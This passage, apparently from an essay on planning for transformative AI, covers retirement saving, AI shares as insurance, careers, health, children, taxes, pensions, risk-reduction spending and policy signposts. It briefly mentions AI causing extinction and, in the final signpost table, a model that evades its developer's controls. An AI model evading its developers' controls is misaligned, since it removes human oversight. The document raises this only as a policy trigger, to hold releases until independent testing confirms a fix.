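At that amount, the last unit saved is worth as much in retirement as it would have been today, so *w* ÷ *s* = 1 ÷ (100 − *s*). This gives:

*s* = 100*w* ÷ (1 + *w*)

The best amount to save is 50 if savings are certain to matter, and 41 if the probability that they will matter, *w*, is 70 percent. Someone who forgot that wages could collapse while property survives would put *w* at 50 percent and save only 33.

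Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes a simpler rule. You estimate the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by the time you retire, and save that percentage of what you would normally save. In the example, the rule gives half of 50, or 25. That is too low even for someone who puts *w* at 50 percent, because the less a person has saved, the more each extra unit is worth to them in retirement. Denkenberger suspects that the right amount is somewhat higher than his rule gives, and he makes an exception for people who expect to lose their jobs to AI soon.

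The rule works better for people with another source of income. If this person will also get a pension of 20 whenever savings matter, the best amount to save is 40 when *w* is 100 percent and 20 when it is 50 percent, which matches the rule exactly.

Saving slightly too little does little harm. If the person saves 33 and then has an ordinary retirement after all, they are about as well off as if their income had been 6 percent lower and they had saved half of it. If they save only 10, it is as if their income had been 40 percent lower. People who expect AI to change everything can therefore reasonably cut their saving by a third, but should cut it to almost nothing only if they are nearly certain.

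A very high return wouldn't change these amounts. If savings grew a thousandfold, the benefit in retirement would be ln(1,000) + ln(*s*), and ln(1,000) is the same however much the person saves. Returns matter more to someone who wants money for something beyond their own comfort, such as medical research, because the thousandth dollar may do nearly as much good as the first.

### Retirement accounts

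The essay *No one in my org puts money in their pension* takes its title from a 2022 conversation with an AI alignment researcher, who said nobody at his workplace put more than the minimum into a pension. One reader replied that recent AI progress had made him regret every contribution to his own. Others said they were still paying in.

People who expect transformative AI soon worry mainly that retirement accounts will lock up their money for decades. *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (jefftk, 2024) argues that American accounts are less restrictive than they look. Workers fund a Roth 401(k) from taxed income, and its growth is tax-free. They can often move the money to another type of account and withdraw their original contributions without a penalty, though sometimes only after leaving the employer. Courts also protect much of the money in bankruptcy, and most means tests for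 public benefits ignore it.

An employer's matching contribution can make a retirement account worthwhile even for a worker who might withdraw the money early. If the employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, a worker who puts in $1,000 has $1,500. After a 10 percent penalty for early withdrawal, $1,350 is left before income tax. Anyone who expects to need the money within a few years is still better off keeping it outside a retirement account.

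### Saving as a race to control AI

Wealth might also decide who controls AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share depends on its wealth at that moment:

*share* = (*household wealth* ÷ *average wealth*)ᵏ

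The shares are then scaled to add up to 100 percent. If *k* is 0, every household gets the same share. If *k* is 1, a household with twice the wealth gets twice as much AI labour. If *k* is 2, it gets four times as much.

Productivity grows 1.8 percent a year before AI arrives and 30 percent a year afterwards. Maresca took arrival dates from two sources, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave more weight to the next few years. These are the interest rates in the first year, before AI arrives:

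| | One-year rate, Cotra's dates | One-year rate, Metaculus dates | 30-year rate, Cotra's dates | 30-year rate, Metaculus dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0 (no race) | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| *k* = 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| *k* = 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

Interest rates are high because only capital, such as machines and buildings, counts towards a household's share of AI. A household that lends its money gives up part of that share, so it demands high interest. Meanwhile, the rush to own capital lowers what capital earns from ordinary production. Households start by saving about 80 percent of the economy's output, and because they all do this, nobody's share rises. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each household has a reason to save more but all would be better off if they saved less.

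Maresca admits that the saving rates are extreme. All households in the model have the same wealth and beliefs about AI, whereas most real families aren't trying to outsave each other. A family that saved hard while others didn't could therefore end up with a larger share.

A more serious problem is that the model fixes the total amount of AI labour, so extra saving only changes who gets it. In reality, savings pay for data centres, which add to the supply of AI labour and may bring transformative AI sooner. Some of the extra saving would then make the whole economy richer. Maresca leaves this for later research.

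An ordinary family's share of AI labour depends heavily on *k*, and nobody knows what *k* would be. Suppose a family has a tenth of the average wealth and, for simplicity, everyone else has the average. If *k* is 1, the family gets a tenth of the average share of AI labour. If *k* is 2, it gets a hundredth, and doubling its savings raises that to only four hundredths.

One reader of *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* (2026) thought that $1,000 might become $1,000,000 by 2040, and that money invested before growth takes off might eventually buy fractions of galaxies. The guide's author replied that this would require the rich to shut billions of people out of the future but still respect the property of someone with a few thousand dollars in shares. The reply is persuasive about galaxies, but less so about the next twenty years, when modest savings could pay for food and rent after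 a job disappears.

### AI shares as insurance

Owning shares in AI companies can partly insure households against losing jobs to AI, since the shares should rise when wages fall. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) explains why the insurance is only partial. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from his outline.

In the model, a "singularity" raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 75 percent (0.5 × 1.5) of what it did before. Dividends from AI stocks grow to 3.2 times their old level, compared with only 1.2 times for other stocks, so AI stocks pay the most when the household most needs the income.

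But the household can't buy everything that gains from AI. Founders and early investors hold large stakes that they don't sell to the public, and some of the companies that will profit most may not exist yet. Ordinary savings are also small next to a lifetime of wages. If someone has $50,000 in AI shares and the share price rises in line with dividends, the gain is $110,000, less than two years of a $60,000 salary.

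The insurance costs money too, because other investors want it and bid up the price.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

If the chance of a singularity is 1 percent, $1,000 of AI shares pays about $38 a year in dividends, while $1,000 of other shares pays about $75. The $37 yearly difference is in effect an insurance premium. A risk of extinction makes the insurance less valuable, because nobody could collect on it after an extinction. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 years of dividends.

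The figures illustrate how the insurance works and don't measure what today's shares are worth. Chen says in a preface that one of the paper's formal results, about when households would want to block AI, is wrong as written, though the prices don't depend on it.

A household's income after a singularity could depend far more on politics than on the shares it owns. In one of Chen's examples, output rises tenfold but displacement halves the household's consumption. A 30 percent tax on the consumption of AI owners, passed on to households, would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its old level, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money.

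AI shares could also fall badly. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), responding to Musk, describes a future in which AI is useful but does little for productivity at first. The data centres don't pay off, the market falls for years, and the government has less tax revenue to pay for pensions. Someone with all their retirement savings in AI companies would then be poor, even though retirement would still work as it does now. A fund that owns shares across the whole market does reasonably well in more of these futures. It already includes the large listed AI companies, so a worker in an exposed job might buy a little more of their shares, but not put all their savings into them.

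Some people have a moral objection to investing in AI companies. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz advises against investing in any AI company that might be short of money, because the investment would speed up a technology he considers dangerous. He makes an exception for most big technology companies, which have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they build.

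### Spending sooner and living normally

*Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* begins with the advice to "take the Italy trip". If AI makes everyone rich, the cost will seem trivial by 2040, and if AI kills everyone, people who postponed the trip will never take it. The guide adds that people in their 30s or younger are usually better off spending a dollar today than after 2050. The advice makes more sense for a single trip than as a general rule about spending, which goes too far because it leaves out a collapse in wages and gives too little weight to an ordinary retirement.

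Many people have already changed how they live. In the 2022 discussion *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, one person reduced their retirement contributions, another planned a long-postponed trip to Thailand, and a third asked out their crushes, which "worked out well". A programmer had lived very cheaply throughout his twenties so he could retire early. When he took time off during the pandemic, he found that not working didn't suit him and wished he had tried it before making the sacrifice. His regret had little to do with AI, but it is a good reason to try a plan briefly before spending a decade on it.

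Mowshowitz makes the best-known case for living normally, although he thinks AI is very likely to end in disaster. He argues that a normal future could still happen, and that people who aren't ready for it will worry about that. Living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, he says, but it soon feels empty, and even the most pessimistic forecasts leave enough years for people to face the consequences. He compares people who fear AI to RAND Corporation staff during the Cold War, who didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they expected a nuclear war that never came.

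A reply to the post *Rational retirement plans* makes a broader version of this argument. Every generation seems to expect the end of the world, whether from the Second Coming, nuclear war or self-replicating machines, and so far every generation has been wrong. This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, and AI has already improved faster than most forecasters expected. But the reply also makes a practical point that doesn't depend on the record, which is that people will find it easier to deal with whatever the world is like in twenty years if they aren't living hand to mouth.

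Fear can also be harmful. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person describes shortening their AI timeline by about twenty years within a few months, and compares this to a terminal diagnosis. Counselling and antidepressants helped. This person still saves for retirement but spends more freely and throws more parties, which is close to the advice in the saving example.

### Careers and education

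Long training is a bet that a skill will keep its value. Suppose a six-year course costs $50,000 a year in lost earnings and then raises pay by $40,000 a year. Ignoring fees and interest, the student needs seven and a half years of work to earn back the $300,000, so the course breaks even thirteen and a half years after it starts. A two-year course with the same yearly loss of earnings that raises pay by $20,000 a year breaks even seven years after it starts. If transformative AI made both qualifications worthless as soon as it arrived, a student who shared Ord's median date of 2038 should think the long course more likely than not to lose money.

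But qualifications don't necessarily lose their value that quickly. In the 2022 discussion, a young doctor in India said he was counting on regulation to keep doctors employed for several years after machines could do their work. He favoured psychiatry, where patients want a human, over radiology and surgery. He had ruled out specialist training that takes more than ten years, and he hoped to become a citizen of a country rich enough to support people without jobs. He feared India would have neither the money to buy what automation produces nor the factories to make it.

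The best plan for work and saving depends on how AI develops. If AI changes little, long training in a respected profession is still one of the safest investments. If wages collapse early, earning and saving now is the better plan. If automation spreads slowly from one occupation to the next, the ability to change jobs matters more than either long training or early saving.

Advice about which skills will last has a poor record. In 2023 Mowshowitz suggested that, on the margin, people should learn to code, adding that if AI wiped out the demand for coding, everyone would have bigger problems. Three years later AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, and young workers were struggling to get hired in the occupations most exposed to AI.

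Two kinds of work look safer. One is work that depends on people knowing and trusting each other, which will resist automation longest according to *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*. The other is skilled manual work, such as plumbing. Pay for manual work rises sharply in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, but that scenario leaves out better robots, and many office workers may also move into the trades. A year or two spent learning a trade could pay for itself before robots can do the work, but it would be unwise to count on thirty years of good earnings.

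However AI develops, training in stages that are each useful on their own is a better choice than a long course that is no use until it is finished. Practice at judging whether an AI system's work is correct is also useful in every case, as long as the person does enough of the work themselves to know what good work looks like. Former colleagues who would hire someone again are valuable in any labour market.

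People can regret either changing careers because of AI or not doing so. *My personal apology to Eliezer Yudkowsky for not working on ASI risk* (2026) is by a man who looked into the dangers of superintelligence in 2022 and decided to do something else. He now works on them full time and thinks the delay may become the biggest regret of his life. *Enough about AI timelines* describes the opposite mistake, in which some people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with a worse project that may achieve less even over the same period. They forget that a project can do some good before it is finished. These accounts come from people who were already worried enough to write about AI online, so they don't show how common either regret is.

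### Debt and housing

Borrowing is risky even for people who expect AI to end the world or make everyone rich. AI might instead take their jobs while courts and banks keep working as usual, and they would then owe the same amount with no salary to pay it. Borrowing still seems attractive to them because the debt might never matter, and one person in the 2022 discussion half-jokingly suggested taking out a mortgage and hoping that a friendly superintelligence would cancel it.

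Mowshowitz advises against large debts other than a mortgage. He points out that a loan due in 2033 gives borrowers little extra to spend if they intend to repay it, because they have to start preparing to repay it now. To come out ahead, they would need to be very confident that the world will change before the loan is due, and to have a good use for the money in the meantime.

A fixed-rate mortgage protects the borrower if AI pushes interest rates up. On a 30-year loan of $300,000 at 6 percent, the borrower pays about $1,800 a month. If rates rose to 10 percent, that payment would stay the same, but a new borrower would pay about $2,630 for a loan of the same size. Payments on a variable-rate mortgage would rise, perhaps when the borrower could least afford it.

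House prices could rise or fall, since land may become more valuable while construction gets cheaper. A house in a city full of office workers could lose value in the same year its owner loses an office job. Owning a house also makes it harder to leave, which is a serious drawback if the work moves elsewhere.

Buying a home can still make sense for a family that wants to stay put, if it could keep up the payments for many months without its main salary. Renting is better for someone who may need to move for work. Either way, emergency savings are useful in any future where people still have bills to pay. According to Fortune, only 55 percent of American adults said they had three months of expenses saved.

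### Health

Expecting transformative AI can make people either more or less careful about their health. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* says that medicine may soon allow much longer lives, so a 35-year-old on a motorcycle could be risking far more than the usual 45 remaining years. One person in the 2022 discussion stopped worrying about car accidents because he no longer expected to live long. He also decided against a mouth guard for teeth grinding, since the damage would come years later.

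A 35-year-old who expects to live another 45 years and takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of death loses, on average, 45 ÷ 1,000 of a year, or about 16 days of life. If they think there is a 30 percent chance that AI kills everyone in ten years, the expected loss falls to 13 days. If they also see a 20 percent chance of living to 150, Amodei's figure, it rises to 18. The two possibilities roughly cancel out, so this person should be about as careful as someone who expects neither.

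Exercise, sleep and treatment for depression improve life within weeks, so they are worthwhile under any AI forecast. The guide adds that Americans aged 15 to 44 can greatly reduce their risk of dying by avoiding drunk driving, hard drugs and violent partners, and this also hardly depends on AI.

Decisions with distant benefits are harder. The guide suggests reading a doctor's "never" as "not for 5–20 years" and putting survival ahead of risky treatments that promise a cure today. This is good advice for a patient who can safely wait, but dangerous for someone whose condition gets worse without treatment, because the future cure may come late or may not repair the damage. Going without the mouth guard carries the same risk, and wearing it is a small nuisance compared with decades of bad teeth.

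Older relatives have less time to wait for better medicine, so the guide recommends spending more time with them now, even if that means giving up a trip to Italy. The advice also holds if medicine doesn't improve, because their time is just as short in that case.

### Having children

Nikola Jurkovic writes in *Mourning a life without AI* that he had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's but probably won't get to. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within twenty years. He also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, but he can't picture an ordinary childhood there and doesn't want to raise simulated children.

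One reader replied that he should have written that he didn't *want* to raise a family. She thought almost anyone who tried would be able to see their children grow up. It later emerged that she put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at about 1 percent, so much of their disagreement about children was a disagreement about the forecast.

A child's odds are much better under a less extreme forecast. If the risk that AI kills everyone were 10 percent a decade, a child born today would have about an 83 percent chance of reaching 18, ignoring other dangers. The same reader pointed out that for much of history around half of all children died before 15, and people still had families. Another objected that those parents didn't expect all their children to die young, while someone with Jurkovic's forecast does.

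People also disagree about whether a short life can be worth starting. Mowshowitz thinks it can, and the Indian doctor still plans to have children even though he thinks they may not survive childhood. A commenter on Mowshowitz's advice has decided not to have children because they couldn't bear for them to die early. No forecast can settle this question, but anyone who decides against children because of AI should at least check how much the decision depends on one number.

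*Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* advises women not to rush, predicting that fertility treatment in the 2030s will make having a baby in one's 40s about as routine as it is in one's 30s today. If that prediction is wrong, a woman who relied on it may no longer be able to have a baby. The advice is sound if it stops someone from settling for the wrong partner out of panic, but it is much riskier for a couple who already want children to postpone them for a treatment that doesn't exist yet. Freezing eggs keeps the possibility open, though it doesn't guarantee a child.

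Parents also have to decide what to prepare their children for. Julia Wise observes in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024) that it would have been premature in 1750 to stop teaching a child blacksmithing or shoemaking, because factories took a long time to replace those trades. She doesn't want to be "a crackpot" whose children are unprepared for a fairly normal future. School still makes sense for that reason, and a child who can read well, make friends and learn new things will be better prepared for most other futures too. A miserable childhood spent competing for one career is harder to justify, since that career may be gone by the time the child grows up.

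## Planning by governments and other institutions

Governments can make decisions that individual families can't, such as who pays for pensions if wages collapse and whether a company may release a dangerous AI system. Because governments work slowly, they have to start building some programmes before they know whether anyone will need them.

### Matching the policy to the size of the change

Retraining works when AI takes one kind of job and employers still want people for another. An accountant can become a nurse if hospitals are hiring nurses. If machines can do both jobs more cheaply, retraining won't help, and people will need income from a source other than work.

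Anthropic (2026) has published a plan for the United States that follows this logic, with stronger measures as unemployment rises.

| Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Training linked to particular employers, temporary top-ups for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, easier entry to licensed occupations, investment accounts for every American |
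| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, payments to people who have used up their benefits, rules that slow job losses at all firms |
| Above past peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, and perhaps a basic income or public stakes in AI companies |

Anthropic sells the technology that might cause the job losses, so it has an interest in which policies governments choose. It doesn't yet endorse any particular tax or basic income for the last row.

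Even the mild measures have a mixed record. Traditional government retraining has often disappointed, while short courses designed with employers have raised incomes significantly. American evidence suggests that topping up displaced workers' pay can pay for itself, but trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Some measures that help when the change is small could do harm if it is large. A tax credit for firms that keep their staff can help workers through a temporary shock, but if demand for human work never recovers, it ties people's income even more closely to jobs that are disappearing.

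Unemployment is also a risky trigger for policy. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to make many people leave the workforce without counting as unemployed. A government that watched only unemployment would still be offering training courses after millions of people had stopped looking for work. Anthropic therefore recommends also watching workforce participation, wages and labour's share of income.

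### Taxes, pensions and public debt

The American government depends heavily on taxing wages. The top federal rate is 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on company profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The full profits and capital gains taxes together take about 40 percent of a shareholder's profit, but retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which own many shares, pay much less.

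The example below assumes average tax rates of 25 percent on labour income, including payroll tax, and 15 percent on capital income. The middle column uses the output and labour share from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030. The last column shows a much larger change.

| | No AI | Extreme scenario | Output up tenfold, labour share 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 132 | 1,000 |
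| Labour income | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Capital income | 40 | 73 | 950 |
| Total tax revenue | 21 | 26 | 155 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 21% | 19.5% | 15.5% |
| Payroll tax at 12.4% of labour income | 7.4 | 7.4 | 6.2 |

Total revenue rises in both AI cases, though more slowly than output. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) makes a similar point in reply to fears of a vanishing tax base. It calculates that revenue would fall below its starting level only if the labour share dropped from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year, and that growth would make up the loss by the second year. These results are less reassuring if government costs also rise, which they probably would, because displaced workers would need support.

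Pensions are more exposed because Social Security, the American public pension system, relies mainly on the payroll tax. The tax takes 12.4 percent of wages up to $184,500 a year (Barron's, *How AI Could Cause Social Security to Run Out of Money Sooner*) and nothing from capital income. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by a third, but payroll revenue doesn't grow at all. Average pay still rises by almost 10 percent because fewer workers share the same total wages. The government uses average wages to set new pensions, so it would owe each new pensioner more without collecting more revenue.

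Social Security is already short of money. Its trustees expect the combined funds to run out in 2034, when revenue would cover 83 percent of benefits, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*. If payroll revenue were a tenth lower than they expect, it would cover only about 75 percent. Congress could pay for pensions from other taxes, such as taxes on AI companies, but those pensions might be easier to cut. President Franklin Roosevelt chose a payroll tax because he wanted workers to feel that they had paid for their pensions, so that no later politician could abolish them.

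Growth could also make public debt easier to carry. With everything measured as a share of GDP, the arithmetic is:

*debt next year* = *debt now* × (1 + *r*) ÷ (1 + *g*) + *deficit before interest*

Suppose government debt equals 100 percent of GDP, the economy grows at 2 percent, the government pays a real interest rate of 2 percent, and the budget balances before interest. Debt then stays at 100 percent of GDP. If growth rises to 5.4 percent, as in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, debt falls to about 97 percent in a year. If the interest rate also rises to 5.4 percent, the gain disappears, although this would take some years because existing bonds keep their original rates.

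Federal debt is about 101 percent of GDP, and the Congressional Budget Office projects it will reach 175 percent by 2056, The Center Square reports. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut deficits by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036. Longer lives, support for displaced workers, lower average tax rates and higher interest rates could offset more than half of that gain. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab are less hopeful about the next few years. In their scenario, rapid growth adds $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, about a tenth of that year's projected deficit.

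These are mostly problems of tax design, because larger changes in the table leave more to tax. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends moving from taxes on wages to taxes on consumption as labour's share of income shrinks, so that the owners of machines pay when they spend. A tax on the AI services consumers buy would fit this plan, but a tax on the chips firms use would discourage investment. If AI systems eventually used most output for their own purposes, there would be too little human consumption to tax, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple model, the best rate is about 4 percent a year. If that capital grew 10 percent a year before tax, it would still grow about 6 percent after tax, and revenue would double every 12 years. This assumes that people could still make the AI systems pay the tax.

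### How much to pay to avoid a catastrophe

Economists measure the value of safety by looking at what people give up for it. Suppose 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they pay $10 million and prevent one death on average. American agencies use a value of about $10 million per life when they write safety rules.

At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person (0.01 × $10 million), which is more than the roughly $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes the whole risk is removed. Removing half of it would be worth $50,000. If people spread the $100,000 payment over 20 years, it would come to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output per person.

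In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) also considers how effectively spending reduces the risk. In his main case, he assumes a 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He also assumes that people care only about their own lives, not about future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

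| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

Jones also gives a quick test for when to spend nothing. It multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of removing that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be 0.3. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend was zero in a third of them and at least 1 percent of GDP in about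 two-thirds, with an average of 8.1 percent across all simulations.

Nobody has measured how much a given sum reduces the risk from AI, so the 15.8 percent is little better than a guess. It would also be more than $4 trillion a year in the United States, far more than AI safety researchers could use well. Yet even 1 percent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion, while Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has grown since, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to reach 1 percent. The case for spending more therefore holds even if Jones's model has large errors, unless spending barely reduces the risk.

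Jones assumes that someone will build the AI. Growiec and Prettner ask whether society should want to build an AI that would raise growth to 30 percent a year but might kill everyone immediately. Their answer depends mostly on risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When it equals 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, however rich people are. Above 1, the value of consumption approaches a ceiling, so people who already live comfortably have little to gain from enormous wealth and should accept very little risk to get it.

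| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | The same, if life loses its value at a hundredth of today's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

The last column changes the level of consumption at which the model treats life as worth no more than death. The published results fit a level about 47,000 times lower than today's consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so life would lose its value only at a little over a dollar a year. The last column instead uses a hundredth of today's consumption, or $560 a year, which is closer to bare subsistence. At the paper's preferred risk aversion, this change alone raises the acceptable risk from well below the median AI researcher's 5 percent estimate to slightly above it. Governments can use the model to see which assumptions matter,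 but not to decide how much risk to accept.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones found that fairly large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also reduces deaths from ordinary causes, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

Growiec and Prettner calculate that, if nobody can stop AI development, avoiding a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, even at a risk aversion of 1. This is much higher than Jones's figures, partly because the risk is ten times larger and partly because the calculation assumes the payment would eliminate the risk, which no available measure would do.

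### Agreeing to share before anyone knows who wins

These models treat society as one person, but some people will gain much more from AI than others. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He thought that behind this "veil of ignorance" they would choose rules that protect the worst off, since anyone might turn out to be one of them.

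A large enough change would put people partly behind a real veil of ignorance. A lawyer can usually assume that she will still earn more than a cleaner in ten years, but she can't be sure of that if AI might wipe out office pay and change the value of every house and share. The larger the change she expects, the less she can predict her future position from her present one, and the more reason she has to want insurance, even if she is entirely selfish.

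Suppose one of two people will have an income of 400 and the other 25, and neither knows which. If each doubling of income is worth the same, this gamble is only as good as a guaranteed income of 100. If sharing doesn't shrink the total, an agreement to share equally would give each of them 212.5, so both should sign it.

One objection is that people who expect to win won't sign. In this example, anyone who is more than 77 percent sure of getting the 400 does better by refusing to share equally, and the founder of an AI company might well be that confident. Once the outcome is known, the winner has no selfish reason to share.

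People who raise this objection could still accept a smaller agreement. Someone who is 90 percent sure of winning would want both people to put about 9 percent of their income into a common pool and split it equally. Only people who are more than 94 percent sure would refuse to pool anything. So uncertainty is a good argument for some insurance, but it isn't enough for everyone to agree to equal shares.

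The winners could also break a promise to share their wealth later, particularly if that wealth gives them control of the government. Property that people already own is harder to take away. Korinek and Lockwood suggest preparing by having public investment funds own part of the AI industry, or by giving everyone shares in AI companies. They also mention windfall clauses, in which companies promise to share any exceptional profits, but these are voluntary and so easier to abandon.

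Small ownership stakes won't replace wages soon. An account that starts with $1,000 and earns 5 percent a year above inflation holds about $1,630 after ten years. Even if its value rose tenfold, it would pay for only a few months of modest living.

### What institutions had done by late 2026

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released an open letter warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. The letter calls for research and for new "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the letter (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it, according to Fortune (2026).

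Daron Acemoglu also supported the letter, although his published estimate of AI's effect on growth is among the lowest. People can therefore agree on the need to prepare even if they expect changes of very different sizes. But Axios points out that the organisers won broad support by keeping the text short and vague. Critics of the letter worry that governments acting early against unknown risks could block large gains in living standards. The letter names no policies, so it doesn't address this concern.

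Scenario work has gone further, though mostly outside government. One public example is the BIS scenario in which weak demand stalls automation. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) worked out how four AI scenarios would affect federal debt, and concluded that policies suited to several of them would be especially valuable. Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, thinks Congress still isn't dealing with AI's effect on the budget. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do some testing of advanced models, which gives governments their own evidence about what AI can do.

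By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of its main proposals on advanced AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. Some *AI 2027* forecasters think AI will more likely than not be able to automate all white-collar work before then.

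### Robust policies and bets

The most robust measures are routine improvements to government that would be useful in almost any future. During the pandemic, many American states' computer systems for paying unemployment benefits broke down under the number of claims, and some states took months to deliver emergency payments. Better systems would help in an ordinary recession as well as in an AI-driven collapse in jobs. Governments would also benefit from faster statistics on AI use and from staff who can test AI models, both of which cost little compared with the mistakes they could prevent.

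Other policies depend on uncertain predictions. A large retraining programme assumes that employers will still want the new skills. Starting a full basic income now assumes that most work will disappear soon, and if it doesn't, the government will have raised taxes for a problem that didn't arise. An immediate ban on more capable AI assumes that the danger is large and that other countries will stop too. If either assumption is wrong, people may lose medical advances and gain little safety.

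A legal power to slow AI development is more robust than an immediate ban, because a government can hold it in reserve. However, officials could use it too early or to favour particular companies. An 18-month delay before the power takes effect would also make its usefulness depend on slow AI progress.

Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different policies. Safety rules should take effect before a model's release, based on what it can do, because a model that helps people make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not anyone sells the model. Support for workers can respond to changes in jobs and pay, provided the government has already built the means to deliver it.

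The following signposts apply that advice. The exact thresholds are debatable, but the government would choose its response to each one in advance.

| Signpost | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in a state | Half a point above its average for the past year | Unemployment benefits automatically last longer |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 in work | Down two points in two years while output grows | Income support opens to people who have used up their benefits or stopped looking for work |
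| Labour share | Down three points from its 2026 level | Congress votes within six months on moving part of pension funding from wages to consumption or capital income |
| Tests of unreleased models | A model gives serious help with making a biological weapon, or evades its developer's controls | The developer holds the release until independent testers confirm that it has fixed the problem |
| Share of AI research that AI has automated | More than half | The government decides within 30 days whether to limit the pace of development |

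The second row specifies an age range so that older workers retiring doesn't cause a false alarm. The three-point threshold for labour share distinguishes Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, in which the share falls by less than one point by 2030, from their substantial scenario, in which it falls by about four points.

The first two responses are fairly automatic because a false alarm would do little harm and people who lose their income can't wait for a debate. The decisions about pensions and pace need a vote or a review because a mistake could do lasting damage. AI companies hold most of the evidence for the last two rows, and Sarma and colleagues warn that competition may make them reluctant to share it. Congress would therefore have to require the companies to report it before either signpost could work.
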